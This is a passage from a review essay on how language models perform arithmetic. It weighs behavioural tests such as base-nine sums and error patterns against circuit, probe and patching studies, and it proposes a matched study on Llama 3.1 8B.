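The bare equation has the lowest accuracy in the table, possibly because it ends at the equals sign while all the other prompts end with a space. The model may predict that space before the answer, even if it has already computed the right number. In the same study, Llama-3-8B was more accurate on sums of three numbers (99.4%) than on sums of two, and the three-number prompts end with a space. The prompts differ in other ways too, so this explanation is only a guess, but a gap in accuracy between formats need not come from the arithmetic.

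Changing only the vocabulary seems to alter the route much less than adding a story does. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) compared circuits for calculations in numerals ("2 * 1 + 3") and in words ("two times one plus three"). The circuits consist of connections between attention heads and MLP layers, so they include the routing. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit found for numerals had a faithfulness of 0.48 on calculations in words, nearly as high as the 0.51 of the circuit found for words. The two circuits were almost interchangeable by this measure, even though accuracy was 96.0% with numerals and 85.2% with words.

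Kisako and colleagues also asked the models to spell out the numerical expression without calculating it. The circuit for this task was noticeably different, which suggests that the circuit depends more on the task than on the symbols. The separation was incomplete, because the spelling circuit still had a faithfulness of 0.41 on the calculation, compared with 0.58 for the calculation's own circuit. Llama-3.1-8B solved only 11.4% of the study's word problems, so the circuit found for them is little evidence of how the model solves such problems correctly.

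### Setting up a problem and computing the answer

Cheng and colleagues separate two skills that an ordinary word problem tests together. If Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes, the model has to find the expression 12 × (50/60) and then work out that it equals 10. They tested each skill alone by asking only for the expression's value in one task and only for the expression in another. In a third task, they replaced the numbers with letters, so there was nothing to calculate.

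Without written steps, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models were better at finding the expression than at calculating its value. Written steps raised accuracy on calculation by an average of 58.7 points across four models, but accuracy on expressions with letters by only 6.7. Cheng and colleagues therefore argue that poor results on altered word problems may reflect bad arithmetic more than bad reasoning. The models still made many mistakes in setting up problems, and Llama-3-8B found only 45.7% of the expressions with letters.

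Their argument is strongest for problems with several steps or new numbers, where the calculation itself can become harder. It does not explain why Llama-3-8B scores 65.3% in words and 96.9% in code, because the multiplications are the same. It also doesn't explain the weaker result in symbols, since a bare equation needs almost no setting up.

If a model scores lower on one wording of a sum than on another, that is good evidence that the lower score underestimates what the model can calculate. The gap does little to show that the model lacks a general method, because it may have failed at reading the problem, moving the numbers into the calculation or producing the answer in the expected form.

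Researchers could help locate the failure by using a patch that cannot contain the answer. For a word problem about 13 × 6 that Llama-3-8B gets wrong, they could copy in the output of layer 14 from a word problem about 12 × 7 that it gets right. At that depth, the patch should carry the operation but not the numbers. If the model then produced 78, it had probably failed to identify the operation as multiplication. If the answer was still wrong, the fault more likely lay in getting the numbers to the calculation or in the calculation itself.

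## Right answers that do not identify the procedure

Llama can name the wrong month after computing the right sum, as Feucht and colleagues found, so a wrong answer does not show that a model added wrongly. Right answers are ambiguous too, and for a more general reason. Suppose a model answers every question in a finite test set $T$ correctly. This rules out any procedure that gets a question in $T$ wrong. Every procedure $P$ with

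$$P(x) = f(x) \quad \text{for all } x \in T$$

remains possible, where $f(x)$ is the correct answer. Some of these procedures fail on questions outside $T$, and a larger test could expose them. Others are right on every possible question and differ only in the steps they take, so no record of answers can tell them apart, however long it is.

A counterfactual variant adds a second set of questions, $T'$, such as sums in base nine. Correct answers on $T'$ rule out procedures that fail there, but not those that work on both sets, such as converting to base ten and back. High accuracy in base nine would therefore be poor evidence that a model uses the column method in particular.

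### Two adders that differ on long carries

Consider an adder that uses the column method with one shortcut. To find the carry into a column, it looks only at the two columns to the right and ignores everything beyond them. With $s_i$ for the sum of the two digits in column $i$, counting from the right, its rule is

$$\text{carry into column } i = 1 \ \text{ if } s_{i-1} \ge 10, \ \text{ or if } s_{i-1} = 9 \text{ and } s_{i-2} \ge 10$$

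and otherwise the carry is 0. Two-digit numbers have only two columns, so this adder agrees with the full column method on all 8,100 two-digit sums. The same is true in base nine, once both procedures use that base's digit table and carry at nine. No set of two-digit sums, in any number of bases, can distinguish them.

The two procedures first differ on three-digit numbers. In 445 + 555, the units produce a carry and the other two columns each sum to 9, so the carry has to pass through both to reach the thousands. The shortcut loses the carry, so the adder outputs 0 instead of 1,000. This kind of error occurs in one of every 225 random three-digit sums, so a test of 100 of them has a 64% chance of missing the difference.

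Some trained networks have this weakness. In *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2025) studied small transformers trained only on arithmetic, with one token per digit. A one-layer model could pass a carry through two columns but not through three or more, so it failed on sums such as 77,778 + 22,222 and got 1.26% of five-digit sums wrong. The shortcut adder would have a similar error rate on random five-digit sums, 1.35%, but so would many other procedures. A two-layer model made no errors in a million sums. The two models give the same answer on almost 99% of five-digit problems.

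### The clock and the pizza

In that example, a long enough carry distinguishes the two procedures. In small networks trained on modular addition, no input can distinguish the procedures, because researchers can test every input and the networks get all of them right. Modular addition means finding the remainder of $a + b$ after division by a fixed number $p$. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) used $p = 59$, which gives only 3,481 pairs. They compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention was fixed to give both numbers equal weight.

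Both networks represent each number by Fourier features, $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$ for the number $a$, with $w = 2\pi k/p$ and a different whole number $k$ for each circle. What happens next differs:

- The clock procedure adds the two angles, as in the account of GPT-J, and so needs products of coordinates.
- The pizza procedure takes the midpoint between the two points, which lies inside the circle, and reads the answer from the midpoint's direction.

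An ordinary clock face, with $p = 12$ and $k = 1$, shows why the pizza procedure works. For 10 + 3, the angles are 300° and 90°. They add up to 390°, or 30°, which is the position of 1. The midpoint between the two points lies in the direction of 15°, half of 30°. Every pair with the answer 1 has its midpoint somewhere on the line through the centre at 15° and 195°, and doubling either angle gives 30°. The network can do the doubling with absolute values, because

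$$|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$$

and absolute values are easier than products for the simple neurons in these networks.

The scores that the two procedures give to a candidate answer $c$ differ by one factor:

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

$$Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

For the correct answer, the clock score is always 1, while the pizza score depends on how far apart the two numbers are. On the clock face, the pizza score is 0.97 for 0 + 1 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3. It is zero for 9 + 3, because 9 and 3 are opposite, so their midpoint is the centre. A single circle is therefore unreliable for the pizza method, but numbers that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on others. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the fixed-attention network to one circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right. It got 91.4% with three circles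 and 100% with all six.

The researchers used this factor to identify the procedure. In the fixed-attention network, the score of the right answer depended strongly on $a - b$. For each of that network's three main circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. The researchers also measured how similarly a score reacts to small changes in each of the two numbers' embeddings, because the reactions should be the same if the network starts by averaging the embeddings. The similarity was 99% in the fixed-attention network and 33% in the standard one.

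The first of these tests uses only the scores that the networks output, so it could tell the two networks apart without access to their weights. A test that records only the final answer discards the information that distinguishes them.

Many of the networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer networks and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers represented numbers on clean circles. The others arranged numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the analysis of those to later work.

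#### Are they two procedures or one?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) disputed the distinction in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They examined the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, looking at the inputs to groups of neurons that share a frequency $k$. In both networks, the number pairs filled a disc, as the pizza description predicts. If a network had already added the angles by this point, all pairs with the same sum would have fallen on one point of a circle. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same disc pattern, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the pure clock procedure does not occur naturally.

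They may be right about the first step, but the networks are not identical. In those with standard attention, a few neurons respond directly to the sum of the angles. The two measures that Zhong and colleagues proposed also still differ on average between the two types of network, although neither separates every case. The evidence fits a single family of solutions, in which attention contributes a varying amount of multiplication, better than two unrelated algorithms.

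*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes this family more generally, using the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which a few remainders can determine a number. For example, a number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 must be 10. In the networks, each frequency similarly narrows the answer to a group of numbers close together on one circle, and the groups for several frequencies have only the right answer in common. The number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of $p$.

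McCracken and colleagues compare the clock and pizza algorithms to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their data differently. On this view, whether two networks use the same procedure depends on how detailed the description is. Networks that share the general scheme can still use different frequencies. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), the random initial weights determine which frequencies a network uses.

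Everyone involved in the dispute could check all 3,481 pairs and read every weight. The answers were the same throughout, so they gave no evidence for either side over the other. The first internal analysis did not settle the dispute either.

### Success in 29 bases

A test across number bases has the same limitation. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained transformers with ten layers to convert numbers from base ten, one digit at a time. The input is a number $N$ from 0 to 999, a base $B$ from 2 to 30 and a digit position $D$, counted from 0 at the right. The correct output is

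$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. For 74 in base nine, which is 82, position 0 gives 2 and position 1 gives 8.

Three networks, trained from different random starting weights, averaged 99.83% accuracy on pairs of numbers and bases absent from their training data. They had seen each number with other bases and each base with other numbers, so the test did not include unfamiliar bases. But they could not have relied on stored answers for whole pairs. From the accuracy alone, one might reasonably conclude that the networks carry out the formula by computing $B^D$, dividing, rounding down and taking the remainder.

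Linear probes supported that conclusion. At the token for the digit position, they predicted $B^D$ with an $R^2$ of 1.00 and the quotient, before or after rounding, with an $R^2$ of 0.96. The final digit became predictable late in the network, at the output, with an $R^2$ of 0.94. A regression on the raw values of $N$, $B$ and $D$ predicted the quotients with an $R^2$ of only 0.50, so a linear relation with the inputs does not fully explain the probes' accuracy.

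In another check, however, many of these quantities were already readable in untrained networks with random weights. For the quotients at the digit-position token, training closed at most about a third of the gap between the random network's score and a perfect one. A random network mixes its inputs in so many ways that a regression can find a combination close to the quotient.

#### What the output receives

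Darade and Thorat tested whether the output uses the quotient by patching the information that attention brings to the output from the digit-position token. When $N = 255$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$, the answer is 15. Changing $N$ to 100 makes both the rounded quotient and the answer 6. If the patched information included the quotient, replacing it in the first problem with the information from the second should push the answer towards 6.

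The table gives the percentage of answers after the researchers replaced everything that this route carries, in all layers.

| The other problem differs in | Original answer kept | Switched to the other problem's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number $N$ | 100 | 0 |
| Base $B$ | 100 | 0 |
| Digit position $D$ | 0 | 99.84 |

The route therefore carries to the output which digit the question asks for, but no information about the number or base that affects the answer. The output relies mainly on early layers. Blocking the route in layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75%, while blocking it in layers 1 to 9 reduced accuracy to 35%. The quotient can still be read at the token in later layers, but it has almost no effect there.

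A search for a smaller circuit gave a similar result. Circuits that kept about a fifth of the attention connections still got 93.4% right. In these circuits, the number, the base and the digit position reach the output by mostly separate routes, and in all three networks they appear to combine only at the output.

The accuracy across 29 bases did not reveal the procedure, and the probes suggested a sequence of steps that this route does not carry out. This conclusion applies only to the route, because Darade and Thorat did not work out how the output combines the three inputs, and the model may still divide and take a remainder there. They directly tested whether the quantities that can be read from the model are also the ones it uses, in a case where the formula determines in advance which quantities to look for.

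### Carries checked one component at a time

Small networks can also have procedures that researchers have traced much further. Quirke and colleagues analysed 44 transformers trained on addition, subtraction or both. Their two-layer addition models write the leftmost digit first, which for 77,778 + 22,222 depends on a carry that starts in the units. According to the study, these models sort each pair of digits into one of three classes:

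- If the digits sum to 10 or more, the column certainly carries.
- If they sum to 8 or less, it certainly does not.
- If they sum to exactly 9, it carries only if the column to its right does.

The model then resolves the uncertain columns from right to left. In 77,778 + 22,222, the units certainly carry, which makes each of the other four columns, all uncertain, carry in turn, so the answer begins with 1.

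Quirke and colleagues checked this account one node at a time. A node is an attention head or an MLP layer at one token position, and a five-digit model used 36 of them. They replaced each node's output with its average and recorded which digits of the answer went wrong and in which problems, grouping the problems by how many columns carry. Then they tested specific claims by patching node outputs from one sum into another. The results agreed, for example, with the claim that one head and the MLP layer after it detect whether the hundreds column carries, and that the first two digits of the answer depend on this.

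The researchers had already rejected two other accounts. In the first, the model used the one-layer model's operations in longer combinations. In the second, it stored each column's sum as a number from 0 to 18 and worked out the whole answer before writing the first digit. Both procedures would add correctly on every input, so no test of answers could have ruled them out. The researchers rejected the first because the model seemed to have too few active nodes to carry it out, and the second because experiments showed that the model still adds each column's digits while writing the answer.

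Two models can share a procedure and still differ in accuracy. All 15 two-layer models for adding numbers of five to 15 digits contained the parts that the final account requires. The models for up to 13 digits each failed on at most three sums per million, but the 14-digit model failed on 199 per million.

This account is far more complete than any account of addition in a large language model, but it has gaps. For some nodes, the data fit either two or three classes of column, and the account would need only small changes to work with either. A node can also be a whole MLP layer, in which case the account describes what the layer computes but not how its neurons compute it. The method also depends on favourable conditions, since each model handles one fixed length and one format, receives one digit per token, and has components that do little else.

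### When matching answers are enough

Someone who only wants correct sums may not care which procedure a model uses, just as people trust pocket calculators without knowing how the circuits carry digits. If two procedures give the same answer on every input that will come up, the results are the same whichever one the model uses.

This is a good reply if the test covers the inputs that matter. A complete test is easy for two-digit addition, but there are ten billion five-digit sums, so a test of those has to use a sample. If a model makes no errors on a million random five-digit sums, its true error rate on such sums is very likely below three per million.

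That guarantee applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the sample, and real sums are not random. For example, people often add shares that make up a whole. To check that 37.25% and 62.75% add up to 100%, a model has to carry from the last digit through three columns that each sum to 9. The adder with the shortcut would answer 90.00, even though it is right on almost 99% of random sums of similar length. Any two percentages with two decimal places that add up to 100% produce a similarly long chain of carries, unless they end in zeros. A user who knows about the shortcut can avoid such problems or add them to the test. The guarantee also doesn't cover longer numbers or a new base, because the sample did not include them.

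Even when two networks give the same answers, differences in how they compute them can affect what happens when people prune or retrain them. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks on modular addition with different learning rules. The networks that generalized all used the same Fourier method, but spread it over different numbers of neurons. With a standard rule, the first layer had the equivalent of about 154 active neurons out of 256. When the researchers equalized the strength of the training signal across neurons, the number rose to 254. Accuracy on new sums was similar, at 99.8% and 97.6% respectively. But the network with fewer active neurons later learned subtraction about twice as fast, mostly by using neurons that had been inactive. The network with more active neurons kept more of its accuracy when the researchers deleted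 neurons at random.

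## How far behavioural tests can stand in for internal analysis

No model appears both in the base-nine test and in a study of internal mechanisms. Wu and colleagues tested four closed models without knowing their size, architecture or training data, and left out open models that could not follow the instructions. Researchers who trace circuits usually need open weights, and most choose models with a few billion parameters. The studies also differ in the problems they set and the answers they analysed.

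| Study | Models | Problems | How the model answers | Answers analysed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3, PaLM-2 | two-digit sums in five bases | with and without a request for steps | right and wrong; outside base ten, only sums that differ from the decimal answer |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | numbers up to 300, four operations | one token, at once | circuit located on right answers |
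| Naganna and colleagues | three Llama models | the same kind, in symbols, words and code | one token, at once | circuit located on right answers |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | sums of numbers from 0 to 99 | one token, at once | all 10,000 sums |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | mainly 36 + 59 | at once | cases chosen because the method worked |
| *The Lookahead Limitation* | Mistral-7B, Gemma-2, Llama 3 8B | sums of two to eleven three-digit numbers | at once, with or without one example | right and wrong, sorted by type of carry |

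The last column may matter most. The base-nine result consists of wrong answers, while two of the circuit studies located their circuits using only problems the model solved. Even if both kinds of study used the same model, a circuit found this way might not produce the model's wrong answers.

Given these limits, few comparisons between the closed models and Llama 3 8B are possible. All of them are close to perfect on ordinary decimal sums, but that reveals little about their methods. GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B also receive problems in a similar form. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) notes that both have a single token for each number up to 999, so each model receives the same token for "45" in base nine as in base ten. It is therefore reasonable to expect decimal habits to interfere in both. No published evidence supports the stronger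 claim that GPT-4 fails in base nine because it has the heuristic neurons found in Llama.

The base-nine test would be hard to apply to the models used in the circuit studies. GPT-J and Pythia were not trained to follow instructions, so they would need worked examples to learn the format. But worked examples greatly improved GPT-4's accuracy in base 8, so adding them would also change the accuracy that the test is meant to measure.

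### Written working

A model that writes out its working can use every digit it has written as input for the next step. The circuit studies describe a single step, in which the prompt ends at the equals sign and the next token is the answer. If GPT-4 is adding in base 9 and writes "5 + 6 is one nine and two left over, carry 1", a circuit for two-digit sums may play no part in the result, because the model adds only single digits.

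Even the base-nine scores without step-by-step prompting may include some working. The prompt in that condition requires the response to end with the result, so other text can come before it. The published responses would show which answers were immediate, but until someone checks them, GPT-4's 23.4% in base nine is only roughly comparable to next-token accuracy.

The internal mechanisms of newer models are even harder to infer from their answers. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models of 2025 with the prompt "What is A + B? Write just the answer." Despite this instruction, a reasoning model such as GPT-5 may still work through the sum before it replies. One version of Gemini 2.5 Pro could also run code, and it usually added the numbers with a short Python script. It did far better than the other models on long sums, and its remaining errors came from not using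 the script or from copying the result wrongly. Its correct answers are evidence about the whole system, but they provide almost no evidence about how the network adds.

Written working can also help an outside tester. If a service lets the user supply the start of the model's reply, a tester can change "carry 1" to "carry 0" in the working and let the model continue. If the answer changes to match, the model was using the written carry. This behavioural test resembles activation patching, but it only reaches steps that appear in the text. It would also guard against mistakenly trusting an explanation the model gives afterwards, such as Haiku's description of the school method for 36 + 59.

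### Errors in one digit

Recording only whether each answer is right or wrong discards useful evidence. Levy and Geva tested Llama 3 8B on 5,000 sums of seven numbers with totals below 1,000, and most of its wrong answers differed from the right ones by exact multiples of 10 or 100. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit, often not the last. If the right answer is 833, the model is more likely to give 633 or 823 than 831 or 834.

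A second task gave a similar result. The model had to pick the larger of two numbers that differed in only one digit. It was wrong 6% of the time when the units differed, 3% for the tens and 8% for the hundreds. A model that compared imprecise estimates of size should be wrong much more often on 121 and 122 than on 121 and 221.

From this, Levy and Geva inferred that the model represents each digit separately instead of storing the value as one quantity. To check this, they trained circular probes, which predict a digit's position on a circle with ten marks, on the activations for most of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the remaining 200. Averaged over all but the earliest layers, the probes got every digit right for 91% of numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral-7B. Probes for digits in other bases were mostly less than 20% accurate, and a probe for the whole value was right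 less than 1% of the time.

The intervention gave weaker support. On prompts of the form "375 + 0 =", Levy and Geva reversed the activation at layer 3 along the two directions that a probe uses. Half a turn on a circle of ten digits adds 5 modulo 10, so reversing the tens digit should change 375 to 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 15% of cases for the hundreds digit, 10% for the tens and 15% for the units. These rates are far above the 0.1% that a random replacement would achieve, so the model does use these directions. About half of the answers counted as close, for example with the right digit changed but off by one. But most attempts did not produce the intended number, and Levy and Geva acknowledge that the model may hold other representations of the number or may have passed on some information before layer 3.

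#### A circle for the tens digit or a circle of period 100

The behavioural inference was a good one, but all three kinds of evidence also fit a different representation. Suppose the model has no separate circle for the tens digit and has instead a circle of period 100, as in the account of GPT-J. A number $n = 10t + u$, with tens digit $t$ and units digit $u$, then has the angle

$$3.6° \times n = 36° \times t + 3.6° \times u$$

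The second term is between 0° and 32.4°. If a probe subtracts the average, 16.2°, every number will lie within 16.2° of the mark for its tens digit. The marks are 36° apart, so if the circle is free of noise, the nearest mark always gives the right digit and the probe for the tens digit will look perfect.

The intervention and the errors do not distinguish the two accounts either. Half a turn on a circle of period 100 adds 50 modulo 100, which also changes 375 to 325. A model with a reliable last digit and a poor estimate of size makes errors in multiples of 10, as GPT-2 XL did when Zhou and colleagues removed its long-period waves.

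The two accounts give 39 different positions. It has the same position as 30 on a circle for the tens digit, but lies right next to 40 on a circle of period 100. Plotting the activations of 30 to 40 in the probe's two directions would show which account is correct, whereas no list of the model's answers could.

### Looking one column ahead

*The Lookahead Limitation* goes further with behavioural data, because it turns an error pattern into a rule that makes numerical predictions. The proposed rule is that models with one-digit tokens, which have to anticipate carries, look only at the next column to the right. With $t$ for the sum of the digits in that column and $k$ for the number of numbers being added, the rule considers two possible carries,

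$$\left\lfloor \frac{t}{10} \right\rfloor \quad\text{and}\quad \left\lfloor \frac{t + c_{\max}}{10} \right\rfloor, \qquad c_{\max} = \left\lfloor \frac{9k}{10} \right\rfloor$$

where $c_{\max}$ is the largest carry that could come from further right. If the two agree, the rule uses that carry. If they differ, it picks one at random.

With two numbers, the smallest and largest possible carries into the first digit differ only when the next column adds up to exactly 9. With four numbers, they differ for nine of the 37 possible totals, including 7, 8 and 9. The rule therefore predicts that adding more numbers makes the first digit less reliable. Accuracy on complete answers did fall steeply. Without an example in the prompt, Mistral-7B correctly answered 93% of sums with two numbers, 65% with three, 42% with four and 20% with five.

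A more specific test used two-number sums sorted by carry, with 100 sums of each kind. The table gives the percentage of first digits the model got right in the first version of the study, which used an older Gemma model with 7 billion parameters.

| Tens column | Carry from the units | Example | One-column rule | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B | Llama 3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| below 9 | no | 231 + 124 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
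| below 9 | yes | 236 + 125 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| 10 or more | no | 252 + 163 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| exactly 9 | yes | 246 + 155 | 50 | 77 | 81 | 100 |
| exactly 9 | no | 256 + 142 | 50 | 71 | 86 | 100 |

Mistral and Gemma fail where the rule predicts. Llama 3 does not, because it writes all three digits as one token and has no carry to predict. When the researchers gave it six-digit numbers, which take two tokens each, its accuracy dropped sharply at the last digit of the first token if the carry came from two columns further right. Where errors occur therefore depends on where the token boundaries fall.

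Probe results partly matched the rule. While Mistral and Gemma were generating the first digit of a three-digit answer, probes predicted the second digit much more accurately than the third, for which accuracy stayed below 24% in every layer. The final version of the paper, published in November 2025, also reports a circuit that supplies information about direct carries from the next column, and interventions that confirm the circuit's role.

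#### Better than the rule allows

The same data show that the rule is too strict. The tens digits look alike in the two hard cases, so a model with no information about the digits to their right cannot tell the cases apart. Favouring "carry" would raise its accuracy in one case and lower it equally in the other, leaving the average at 50%. Mistral averaged 74% and Gemma about 84%, so both must have had some information about the units. This fits the probes, whose 24% accuracy is low but above the 10% expected from guessing.

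*The Lookahead Limitation* gives the rule's accuracy on the first digit as 97.4% for sums of two numbers and calls this an upper bound for the models. That figure treats the 19 possible column totals as equally likely. With random digits, a total of 9 occurs 10% of the time, so the rule would be right in only about 95% of cases. Mistral reached 94.0% without an example and Gemma-2-2B 92.2%, both within that bound, but Gemma-2-9B reached 98.8%. The paper suggests that Gemma-2-9B tends to write the carry when unsure. That would explain good results on sums that need the carry, but not the overall score, because always making the same guess when unsure gives at most about 95.5%.

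A graded estimate of the carry, such as the carry potential that Wen and colleagues found in Qwen3-4B, may fit better. With the noise they used (a standard deviation of 0.05), its predictions for individual sums differ from those of the one-column rule. The table gives the predictions in percent.

| Sum | Tens column | Quantity before rounding | Errors with the one-column rule | Errors with the noisy estimate |
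| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 251 + 140 | 9 | 0.91 | 50 | 4 |
| 255 + 144 | 9 | 0.99 | 50 | 42 |
| 259 + 149 | 9 | 1.08 | 50 | 5 |
| 251 + 150 | 10 | 1.01 | 0 | 42 |
| 249 + 149 | 8 | 0.98 | 0 | 34 |

With the same noise, the estimate predicts 68% accuracy when the tens add up to 9 and a carry arrives, and 76% when they add up to 9 and no carry arrives. The average, 72%, is close to Mistral's 74%. The close match is partly luck, since the noise level comes from a different model and from sums of three ten-digit numbers. Still, accuracy on the five kinds of sum in this table would help a lot in deciding between the explanations, without access to the model's internals.

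When the models got the first digit of 246 + 155 = 401 wrong, they tended to write 391, not 301. A model that handled each digit separately would get the other two digits right and write 301. The number 391 is close to 401 and ends in 1, as one would expect if the models combined rough size with the last digit. For 256 + 142 = 398, the typical error was 400, which is close in size but has the wrong last digit. So the digit-by-digit errors that Levy and Geva found in Llama do not appear in the same form in models that write one digit at a time.

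### The same analysis on closed models

Error patterns are especially useful when nobody outside the company can inspect a model's internals. Bie and colleagues gave each model 10,000 sums, 100 for every length from one to 100 digits. Apart from the version of Gemini that could run code, every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew. Two kinds of error explained 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's.

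In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted a few places to the left or right. Bie and colleagues counted a wrong answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched those of such a shifted sum. A random answer would pass this test about 0.002% of the time, so the matches are unlikely to be coincidences.

Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o most often misaligned the numbers by three places, and the Gemini and Gemma models by one. Gemma splits numbers into single digits, while GPT-4o uses tokens of up to three digits, so a shift of one token would explain both patterns. Here, a behavioural test alone suggests how a model splits numbers into tokens, which a company might not disclose.

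A close carry error is a missing carry where the column adds up to exactly 10, or an unnecessary one where it adds up to 9. The test is whether the first wrong digit is off by one in the direction such an error would cause. In long random sums, about 19% of columns add up to 9 or 10, including incoming carries, so a random wrong digit would match about 2% of the time. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were close carry errors.

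Bie and colleagues found that these errors look largely independent. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability $p$, it gets a sum with $n$ of them right with probability $(1-p)^n$. A sum of two 100-digit numbers has about 19 close carries, so an error rate of 1% per carry would leave about 83% of such sums free of carry errors. This describes a model that follows something like the column method and makes random mistakes, which is more informative than "accuracy falls with length". This description may apply more to the written or hidden working of a reasoning model than to any single step inside it.

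The classification groups columns whose own digits add up to 10 with columns whose digits add up to 9 and where a carry brings the total to 10. The one-column rule predicts missed carries only in the second case, whereas a noisy estimate predicts them in both. Counting the two cases separately would let researchers extend the comparison from small open models to large closed ones.

### Three positions on substitution

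Researchers disagree about how far behavioural tests can replace internal analysis. Wu and colleagues treat performance on altered tasks as a "measurable proxy" for how well a model generalizes and for its underlying reasoning. On this view, the base-nine sums matter mainly as evidence of the ability behind them. Such tests also work on closed models, cover thousands of problems and produce a number that others can check.

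Behavioural tests are weakest at supporting negative conclusions. Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker is able to do, from performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. Wu and colleagues apply this distinction to people, who may have an ability and still do badly under unfamiliar conditions, but the same caution is reasonable for models. They also concede that no one can rule out a prompt that would close the models' gap. So although correct answers in base nine show that a model can add in that base, wrong answers show only that it did not do so under the prompts used.

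Barez and colleagues take the opposite position, at least for claims about mechanism, because different computations can produce identical outputs. This argument is sound, and the clock and pizza networks show that it applies to real systems, but it applies only to claims about how a model computes. Someone who needs to know how often a model adds invoices correctly learns little from its circuit. For example, one of the small networks that Quirke and colleagues analysed contained all the parts of a correct procedure and still made far more errors than similar models.

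The 2026 paper *Position* takes the third view, that behavioural tests should find the patterns and internal work should explain them. Levy and Geva's work and *The Lookahead Limitation* both roughly followed this approach, which seems the most useful of the three. However, it understates the role of internal evidence, which can also correct a behavioural conclusion about ability, as when Llama output the wrong month but represented the right sum internally. Ability and mechanism are different levels of description, but a claim that a model cannot do something usually depends on both.

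### What outputs can settle

The table sorts the main claims in this debate by whether inputs and outputs are enough to decide them.

| Claim | Are outputs enough? | Evidence needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model gets 97% of sums in a given range right | yes | a random sample from that range |
| Accuracy depends on the base or the wording | yes | the same or matched sums in each condition |
| Errors follow carries, token boundaries or pairs of digits | yes | wrong answers sorted by features of the problem |
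| A particular rule produces the errors | they can refute it, but not single it out | sums on which rival rules predict different answers |
| The model cannot add in base nine | no | many prompts, and a search for the right sum inside failed runs |
| A failed run contained the right sum | rarely | patching into another problem |
| Certain neurons or layers produce the answer | no | ablation and patching |
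| The model uses one of two procedures that always give the same answer | no | the internal steps, or sometimes the scores of all possible answers |

A model's wrong answers rarely reveal an intermediate result. One that does is 74 for the base-nine problem 45 + 36, because 74 is the correct sum written in decimal.

The scores mentioned in the last row give an intermediate level of access, because a company can reveal the probabilities of possible answers without publishing the model's weights. The clock and pizza networks chose identical answers, but their scores varied in different ways. A tester who has the scores can also see when a model was close to the right answer, for example when it answers 81 in base nine but gives the correct 82 almost the same probability.

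Behavioural work has the most room to improve on the fourth row. If a model adds in base ten, for instance, we can predict its exact wrong answer to every base-nine sum that requires a carry. Finding those answers would make it very likely that the model relies on decimal addition, but would not show whether it got them from heuristic neurons, circles or a digit table.

### A matched study

The most direct way to find out how well behavioural tests can replace internal analysis is to use both on the same model and the same problems. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B would be a natural choice because much of the existing work concerns closely related models. It can probably follow a prompt that names a base, but researchers would first have to confirm this with the comprehension check.

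There are 5,184 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers in base nine. Each is also a valid pair of decimal numbers, so the model could be given the same digits in both conditions, with only the named base changed. The answer depends on the base in 3,924 of the pairs. The other 1,260 would serve as a control, since a model that adds in decimal when asked for base nine would still get them right. No answer has more than three digits in either base, so each is a single token and the model can reply without written working.

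The study could proceed as follows:

1. Divide the pairs at random into two halves and set one aside.
2. On the first half, locate the components that matter in each base, using wrong answers as well as right ones.
3. Write down what these components do, for example "adds the last digits on a circle of period 10".
4. From that description alone, predict the model's answer to every sum in the second half, and publish the predictions.
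5. Only then run the model on the second half.

It would also help to run the circuit on the second half with the outputs of all other components replaced by their averages. If the circuit's answers match the model's, the researchers have found the right components. If the predictions from the written description also match, they have understood what those components do. A circuit can pass the first test and fail the second, and researchers have put most published circuits through only something like the first.

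The predictions need a strong baseline, so a second team without access to the internals would study the model's answers to the first half and predict its answers to the second. It could use the base-ten adder, the one-column rule or any statistical pattern in the errors. Each team would be scored on how often it predicts the exact wrong answer the model gives. With about 1,960 base-dependent sums in the second half, the margin of error on either team's overall score would be about two percentage points, small enough to detect a moderate difference.

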